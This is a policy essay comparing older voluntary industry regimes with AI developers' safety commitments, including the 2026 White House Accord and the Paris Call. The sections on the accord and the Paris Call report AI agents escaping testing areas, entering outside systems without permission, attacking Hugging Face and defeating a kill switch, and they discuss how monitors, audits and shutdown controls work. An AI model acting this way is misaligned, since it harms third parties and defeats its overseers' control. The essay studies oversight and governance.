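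Suppose that industry backed 80 of 100 regimes, and that a quarter of regimes work whether or not industry backed them. Industry support makes no difference in this example, but industry-backed regimes account for 80 per cent of both the failures (60 of 75) and the successes (20 of 25), because they are 80 per cent of all regimes. Someone who collects only failures may wrongly conclude that industry support is harmful.

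Larger samples avoid some of this problem. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) pooled earlier evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes that together covered more than 30,000 firms. Firms outside the programmes improved their environmental performance by about 8 per cent more than participants did, and the gap was widest in programmes where firms monitored themselves. This matches the record of Responsible Care.

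Independent checks seem to help in some programmes but not in others. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, finds that ISO 14001 certification attracted cleaner firms and then improved them further. Certification under Responsible Care did not have that effect.

In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, reviewed 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society set standards together. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy, though they could be useful for learning and building trust. Few gave the affected workers or communities a seat on the governing body. There was little good research on the initiatives' effects, so the review is stronger on their design, and an initiative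 with poor procedures may still do some good that has not been measured.

### The comparison nobody can observe

Comparing members with non-members is better than looking at members alone, but it can miss an agreement's largest effect. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether emissions would have fallen anyway without a voluntary programme. If the programme pre-empted a law, emissions should instead be compared with what they would have been under that law.

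Suppose that members of a programme and non-members both cut pollution by 10 per cent, and that without the programme a law would have made everyone cut it by 40 per cent. A study comparing the two groups would find that the programme had no effect, even though it prevented a further cut of 30 percentage points. If no law was coming and both groups learned cheaper methods from the programme, the same study would miss the benefit. The Montreal Protocol has no non-members to use for comparison, so judging its effect requires projecting what CFC production would have been without it.

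Neither Darnall and Sides nor MSI Integrity can test whether firms' support predicts weak rules, because their samples are mostly schemes that firms joined willingly. A proper test would start with a list of proposed agreements, including those that nobody signed. It would record what each industry said before the outcome was known, then compare the results, controlling for how strong the threat of a law had been. No such study seems to exist for international regimes.

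The table compares the cases on this basis. The cases are too few and too hand-picked for a statistical test, and identifying the "feared alternative" often requires a judgement about motives.

| Regime | Feared alternative | Verifier | Penalty | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Consumers turning against diamonds | Governments and peer review; most firms self-certify warranties | Suspension or expulsion, seldom used | Consensus of governments | Wide coverage and shared statistics, but serious breaches went unpunished |
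| Cocoa protocol | US labelling law | Surveys, some with US government funding | None | Agreement between industry and sponsors | Missed deadlines and the 70 per cent target |
| Responsible Care (US) | Public hostility after Bhopal | Firms themselves; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | Trade association | No clear cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Basel II | Cruder capital rules | Banks' own estimates, with supervisors approving the models | Supervisory action | Committee of supervisors, then national law | Banks understated risk; regulators later added a floor |
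| Montreal Protocol | Stricter US law | National reports, checked against air samples | Trade limits, mainly on non-members | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote on adjustments | 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Lost exports and a damaged reputation | OPCW inspectors | Loss of rights; trade limits on non-members | Voting if consensus fails | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some states still cheated |
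| Bangladesh Accord | Scandal after Rana Plaza | Engineers hired by the Accord | Arbitration for brands; lost orders for factories | Brands and unions with equal seats | About 90 per cent of initial hazards fixed by late 2018 |
| Bangladesh Alliance | The same scandal, and liability under the Accord | Inspectors approved by the Alliance | Expulsion for brands; lost orders for factories | Board of companies and outside members | 93 per cent of repairs reported complete in 2018 |

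## What AI developers have signed and whether they complied

Since 2023, frontier developers have endorsed at least seven sets of safety promises. Anthropic and OpenAI signed nearly all of them. Only the European Union's code of practice is backed by a law with fines. The table compares the six main texts on roughly the same points used to compare the older regimes. "National" means a pledge made to one government, even if some foreign companies joined.

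| Agreement | Reach | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Penalty | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | National | Companies, within eight broad promises | Companies report on themselves | None | Meant to last until similar rules become law |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | International | Each company sets its own risk limits | Companies decide how to involve outsiders | None | Each company can rewrite its own framework |
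| EU code of practice, 2025 | International | Independent experts drafted it and the European Commission approved it | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | The AI Office organises reviews |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | International | Companies | Nobody in particular | None | By agreement among signatories |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | National | Signatories, at regular meetings | Internal teams and outside auditors | None | Further meetings, possibly a later law |
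| Paris Call, November 2026 | International | No shared risk limits | Outside testers | None reported | By agreement among signatories |

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside testers, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Finally, they promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what each model can and cannot do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as disease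 and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023. The companies meant to keep their promises until regulations on much the same subjects took effect. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and a company that broke a promise faced no stated penalty, although American consumer protection law can apply to a firm that deceives its customers.

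Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that promise. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent, so even they left a good deal undisclosed.

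These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. A company with excellent security that never described it would score zero, and companies have some reason to keep the details of their defences secret. But a company can name the standard it follows, or the firm that tested its defences, without helping an attacker. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The 2023 promises did not require this for most items, so a low score may mean that a company broke a promise, or only that it kept the promise without disclosing how.

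Biden also signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes how Trump brought part of it back on 2 June 2026, with a framework for the government to review "covered frontier models" before release. Taking part is voluntary, so the reporting duty has not returned.

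### The Seoul commitments and missing red lines

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced. A few others joined later. The signatories included the main American developers as well as Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, that is a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 text, because it could require a company to abandon a product.

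However, the company chose the thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. It had to explain how it involved outsiders, such as governments and academics, in these decisions, but it could decide how large a role to give them.

Most of the large developers published a framework, which was the easiest commitment to check. By early 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had done so. Several other signatories had missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft in time for the Paris summit, and it covered unspecified future models but none that xAI was then developing. The company gave itself three more months, missed that date too, and published its framework in August.

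A company can rewrite the document instead of keeping to it. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise to hold back when its safeguards fell short with one that depends partly on where its competitors stand. A serious argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may leave development to careless ones. But if every company makes its restraint depend on the others, the promise not to deploy protects the public least when competition is most intense.

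At the time of the Seoul summit, according to TVC News, governments and AI companies agreed that the Paris summit would define common red lines, meaning levels of risk that would require international action. The Paris summit did not define them. Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity", and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

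### When a model counts as released

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Millions of people could use the model before Google published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April.

That August, sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Those commitments call for transparency about how companies assess risk and whether outsiders, including governments, take part. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers. It had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March release experimental.

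The parliamentarians had the better argument on substance, because a safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a model when people begin to use it, and calling the model experimental does not make it less capable. Google had a reasonable case on the wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline and does not require a report to come out with the model. The 2023 White House promises were clearer, since they covered reports for all significant new releases within their scope, but "significant" was also open to argument.

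OpenAI used similar leeway a few weeks after the Gemini release, when it published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may well have been right, as OpenAI had stronger models at the time. But there was no outside body to decide the question, so OpenAI decided for itself whether it had to publish a report.

### The European code and the law behind it

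The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is formally voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most capable models.

The code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. A signatory to the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before selling the model in Europe. It should normally also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. It must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen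 days for some other serious harms.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed despite warning that Europe's rules could slow AI development.

Although it refused to sign, Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements and show by some other route that it does. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, restrict a model's sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Meta's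 2024 revenue of about $164 billion would be nearly $5 billion.

California also turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies still choose their own limits, but the state can punish them for ignoring those limits, which no signatory of the Seoul commitments could do.

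At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, by contrast, companies endorsed voluntary commitments to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, and to improve their testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both would be useful, particularly in India, but they have little to do with safety limits, and neither would stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

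### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American accord of 29 September 2026 followed a series of accidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing area and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

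Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to the White House and signed the accord with six of them. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. The title uses "super intelligence" because Trump decided that the government should call AI that, so it does not limit the accord to machines cleverer than people. The accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

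The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as mandating four layers of controls and audits, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, shows that it uses the word "should".

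Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should separately assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everybody involved and make sure the company deals with their findings.

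The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They committed to the measures whether or not they become law, though they accepted that legislation might eventually make sense. The accord sets no risk limit, no date for the first audit and no consequence for skipping it.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the first of the four layers, OpenAI's controls, should have kept its agents inside the testing area. If the controls failed, the internal team should have noticed and arranged a repair, the outside auditor should have examined why they had failed, and the board committee should have seen both reports. That would be an improvement if bad news had previously not been reaching the board. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems,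 according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

But none of the four layers requires the company to tell Hugging Face, the government or the public what happened, or to delay a model while it repairs the controls. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings. The accord also does not specify who pays the evaluators. In Gujarat, where factories both chose and paid their environmental auditors, the auditors often reported pollution as lower than it was.

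The auditor also has a fairly narrow task, which is to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what those controls are meant to do, so a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. Outside certification under Responsible Care had much the same flaw.

The board committee's independence also depends on who elects the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes. A committee there might still ask hard questions, but its members would be examining a programme run by the person who can replace them. TechSpot reports that Trump spoke of creating a board to oversee AI safety without saying who would sit on it. He may have meant these committees, since the text provides for no national board.

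### How the accord might be enforced

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". When asked about models used for harm, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could step in. All three would normally act after an attack or against the attacker, whereas the accord is meant to prevent accidents inside the companies.

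Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that security laws already punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The fear of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful beforehand, and OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the attack on Hugging Face. But damages can't compensate everybody if the accident is large enough, and the company may be the only one with the evidence a court needs.

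Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' own leaders. This would reduce secrecy but would not be enough to make the reports accurate. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a public authority, and many of their readings were false. California passed the first state law on standards for AI audits that same September, which might do more to improve audit quality.

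According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse over a law of its own, and Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing found that three quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious damage.

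Supporters see value in the accord even without penalties. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, though questions remain. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord as written gives outsiders little to compare the companies' conduct with. They will have more if the regular meetings produce a specific standard, such as a minimum list of tests or a rule on who may serve as auditor.

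### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

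Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Although these four had not signed, Macron wrote afterwards that "everyone" had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models' risks, better sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

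The Paris Call is a political declaration, not a treaty. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a press release from Macron's office, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement". The signatories recognise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Much of the opening is about the benefits of AI, including a passage on AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, which also appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

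The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting their models down. The second promise goes beyond the White House accord, which relies mainly on monitoring and repair. It also addressed a known weakness. TechSpot had reported in September that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. A shutdown mechanism is only useful if it works on a system that is already misbehaving, so the outside testers would need to try it under realistic conditions, including on models running in many places at once.

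The signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, so each company can decide for itself when to shut down, even though doing so might lose it customers and an advantage over rivals. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The objection is fair, although LawZero, the safety organisation founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported the text. Governments had meant to agree on common limits in the same city twenty-one months earlier.

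The six governments have uneven power over the companies that signed. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American. France, Finland and the Netherlands have some power over the American companies through the EU's AI Act, which covers any model sold in Europe. The Paris Call may therefore matter most if European regulators treat its promises as evidence of what a responsible developer can reasonably do.

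A further pledge followed within a month. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred" approach to AI. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited the participants to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the framework but has no power to punish a company.

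### What evaluators inside a company can see

In most outside testing of AI models, the tester gets the model shortly before release, tries to make it do dangerous things and writes a report. This can show what the model is able to do, but not whether the company ignored a warning during training, switched off a monitor or left out an awkward result.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill that gap. They are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff, so they could in principle follow a problem from first warning to repair. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in the autumn of 2026, without waiting for other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes legislation, Amodei (2026) writes that the work has begun and that the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry".

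The similarity is limited, because an outside auditor who visited once a year would satisfy the accord but would see much less than someone with a desk, a login and colleagues to ask. Employee-like access also has risks. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and a company that can withdraw access at will has some power over what they write. Evaluators' right to publish is therefore as important as their access.

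METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Taking no payment removes the most obvious reason to flatter the companies, but METR still depends on each company's willingness to let it test the next model.

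## How much a developer's endorsement says about an AI agreement

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the Paris Call, the head of Anthropic proposed a law that would let the American government block the training of an AI model. The same day, OpenAI's co-founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Some critics expect the companies' support to produce lax rules, while others expect rules strict enough to keep smaller companies out.

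### Too lax, or too strict for everybody else

Some experts share the fear of lax rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. A company sets the agenda when officials start from its safety framework and ask how to improve it, instead of asking what the public needs.

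Most of these experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying it has while the debate is still open. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that a later study found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 news stories about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits, but attempts at capture alone do not meet Daniel Carpenter's test for it.

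Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety research can help keep rules voluntary. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, but also as too new to write into law. Together, these claims favour voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the second claim in 2024 in response to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. He wrote that the young science of testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the fight against the bill by large parts of the industry with the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American government that August.

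Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and even useful tests can serve pre-emption.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but doubts that an industry can police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that the law requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work to eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. The Gujarat reforms would not solve this problem, because an evaluator whom a public body assigns and pays may still hope for a job at the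 company.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has the opposite fear. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop seeking relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred to rely on product liability to discipline the labs. In November he called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs could absorb its fixed costs but small companies could not.

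David Sacks's most specific complaint is about the threshold at which the rules would apply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* explains that they would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). The leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many.

One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry because training a frontier model could already cost billions of dollars. That reasoning holds at the frontier but not at Sacks's threshold. If cost rises in proportion to computing, and a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, a model at the threshold costs about $10 million. A company training at that scale might well struggle with audits designed for Anthropic. This is a good argument for raising the threshold or giving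 small developers lighter duties, but a poor one for exempting the largest labs. Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because small models that anybody can download and modify carry risks of their own.

There is some evidence against the charge that developers support regulation to exclude competitors. Although it opposes a central AI regulator, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and have often exploited existing rules instead. In 2024 one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that developers had no reason to build such barriers until they could sell their products successfully. That argument has since weakened. By September 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell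 shares to the public.

A law that requires every lab to do what Anthropic already does would change nothing for Anthropic but a great deal for a less careful rival. A company might back such a law to burden its rivals, a motive that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues and that Karpf suspects in Amodei. The public might still benefit if Anthropic's practices are good. Judging how demanding such a law is requires asking what the company that proposed it would have to change.

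### What the developers asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a plan with three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered this urgent because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

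The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei wants a law because voluntary promises do not bind every company, but still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

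These proposals count against the view that firms endorse only rules that will not bind them. A compulsory wait would delay revenue, and a government with the power to block training could stop Anthropic's most valuable project. Anthropic has also accepted a modest setback that no law required, delaying the start of training on its next model by six weeks.

A leading company gives up less than it seems to, however, if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal can still be sincere, because a company that would lose too much by being cautious alone may gladly accept a rule that slows everyone, much as DuPont preferred worldwide limits on CFCs to American ones. But Anthropic's support for a shared wait is weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices than its support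 for a rule that applied only to Anthropic would be.

Employees had already made a related appeal in July 2026, when more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as moderating when AIs above a certain capability level may be developed in one country or worldwide. The letter is better evidence of real concern than a corporate statement, because its signatories know the systems and most of them do not run the companies' lobbying. But they asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, which would burden their employers much less than an actual slowdown.

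Regulators also need developers' help with drafting, because they can't write sensible rules about training without people who have done it, and most of those people work for the companies. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. Industry participation helped the Chemical Weapons Convention but did harm under Basel II, where banks' own estimates set their capital requirements.

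*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, since their public submissions should then be full of it. Public comments reveal little about private meetings, or about draft bills that companies hand to legislators.

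### The bill behind the essays

On 16 October, Politico published one such draft, a confidential bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. This is a rare chance to compare a developer's public endorsement with the clauses it proposed in private.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws, though Anthropic's *Policy on the AI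 Exponential*, the framework behind it, would let states keep control of matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. That is plausible, because the government was already stopping some models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

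There is a good case for written criteria, since a government that can block a product for unstated reasons can also use that power to reward its friends. But a requirement that danger be "imminent" is hard to meet. Suppose evaluators find that a model is likely to escape its developer's control once customers give it more tools, perhaps in six months. On the day of release the danger is foreseeable but may not be imminent, so the government might have to allow the release and wait.

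The payment clause has a similar gap. It prevents a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but under Anthropic's framework the developer would still hire the evaluator. An evaluator who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that lawmakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet in legislative form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because a first draft often becomes the starting point for negotiation, and busy offices are more likely to copy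 text from a bill than from an essay.

Sacks, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too broad. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If both sets of critics were right, the draft had some features of a captured law, because it would limit the government's power over the largest labs and place new burdens on their smaller competitors. Congress had not enacted it.

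Anthropic said it would revise its leaked AI safety bill after criticism over safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed that the government be able to block training as well as releases. Whether the criticism prompted this proposal or it was already planned, the new position is worth more once it appears in a bill.

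### How far the diamond comparison goes

The Kimberley Process had to reach thousands of small family businesses, whereas a dozen or so companies train the most capable AI models. Having so few companies makes inspection much more practical, because the inspectorate would be tiny compared with the system that covers about 5,000 chemical plants. But it also gives each company more influence. Dickinson lists concentrated resources, fast innovation and regulators' lack of information among the conditions that make capture more likely, and all three are present in AI.

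Standards for AI also become outdated much faster than standards for diamonds. The Kimberley Process still uses its original definition, but rough diamonds haven't changed, while the significance of 10²⁵ FLOPs of training changes every year. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies cross that line. Meanwhile, capable models may stay below it, because a developer can use less computing for training and more when people use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOPs of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts at each answer. Requiring consensus for every change would therefore do more damage in an AI agreement than it did in the Kimberley Process. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote is a better precedent.

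Rivalry between states makes the developers' support less decisive. The diamond industry and the main shipowners' body both backed reforms that governments then blocked, and governments care far more about leading in AI than about either trade. Even sincere promises from every American developer would not bind China. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on the technology, and he applauds the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. An agreement to slow down would require much more trust than a hotline, because a country that secretly continued could gain a decisive lead.

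A more hopeful difference is that an AI disaster could harm the people who caused it. Diamond traders in Antwerp were in no danger from the shootings at Marange, but a swarm of agents that took over the internet would hurt AI companies along with everybody else. This kind of exposure seems to have mattered in Responsible Care, whose members probably had fewer accidents at their own plants but did not clearly cut the pollution that affected other people. By the same reasoning, developers' support for an agreement should be more sincere when it covers losing control of a model than when it covers bias, privacy or lost jobs.

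Self-interest only partly restrains a developer. A company that moves first keeps most of the profit but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong. It may also think that a rival will run the same risk anyway, so holding back would protect nobody. A developer can therefore sincerely fear a disaster, ask for a law to prevent it and still contribute to the danger until the law takes effect.

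Verification is harder to judge because much of it is still in development. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that was trying to cheat. These are one researcher's ratings, though a second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. If the ratings are roughly right, outsiders can already check a cooperative company fairly well, but rival governments cannot yet rely on the same methods to check each other.

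### Moving the check outside the company

Embedded evaluators still depend on a company to let them in, unless a law requires it to. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies, based on whether their regulation met international standards. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. A country might have to apply both measures to be certified.

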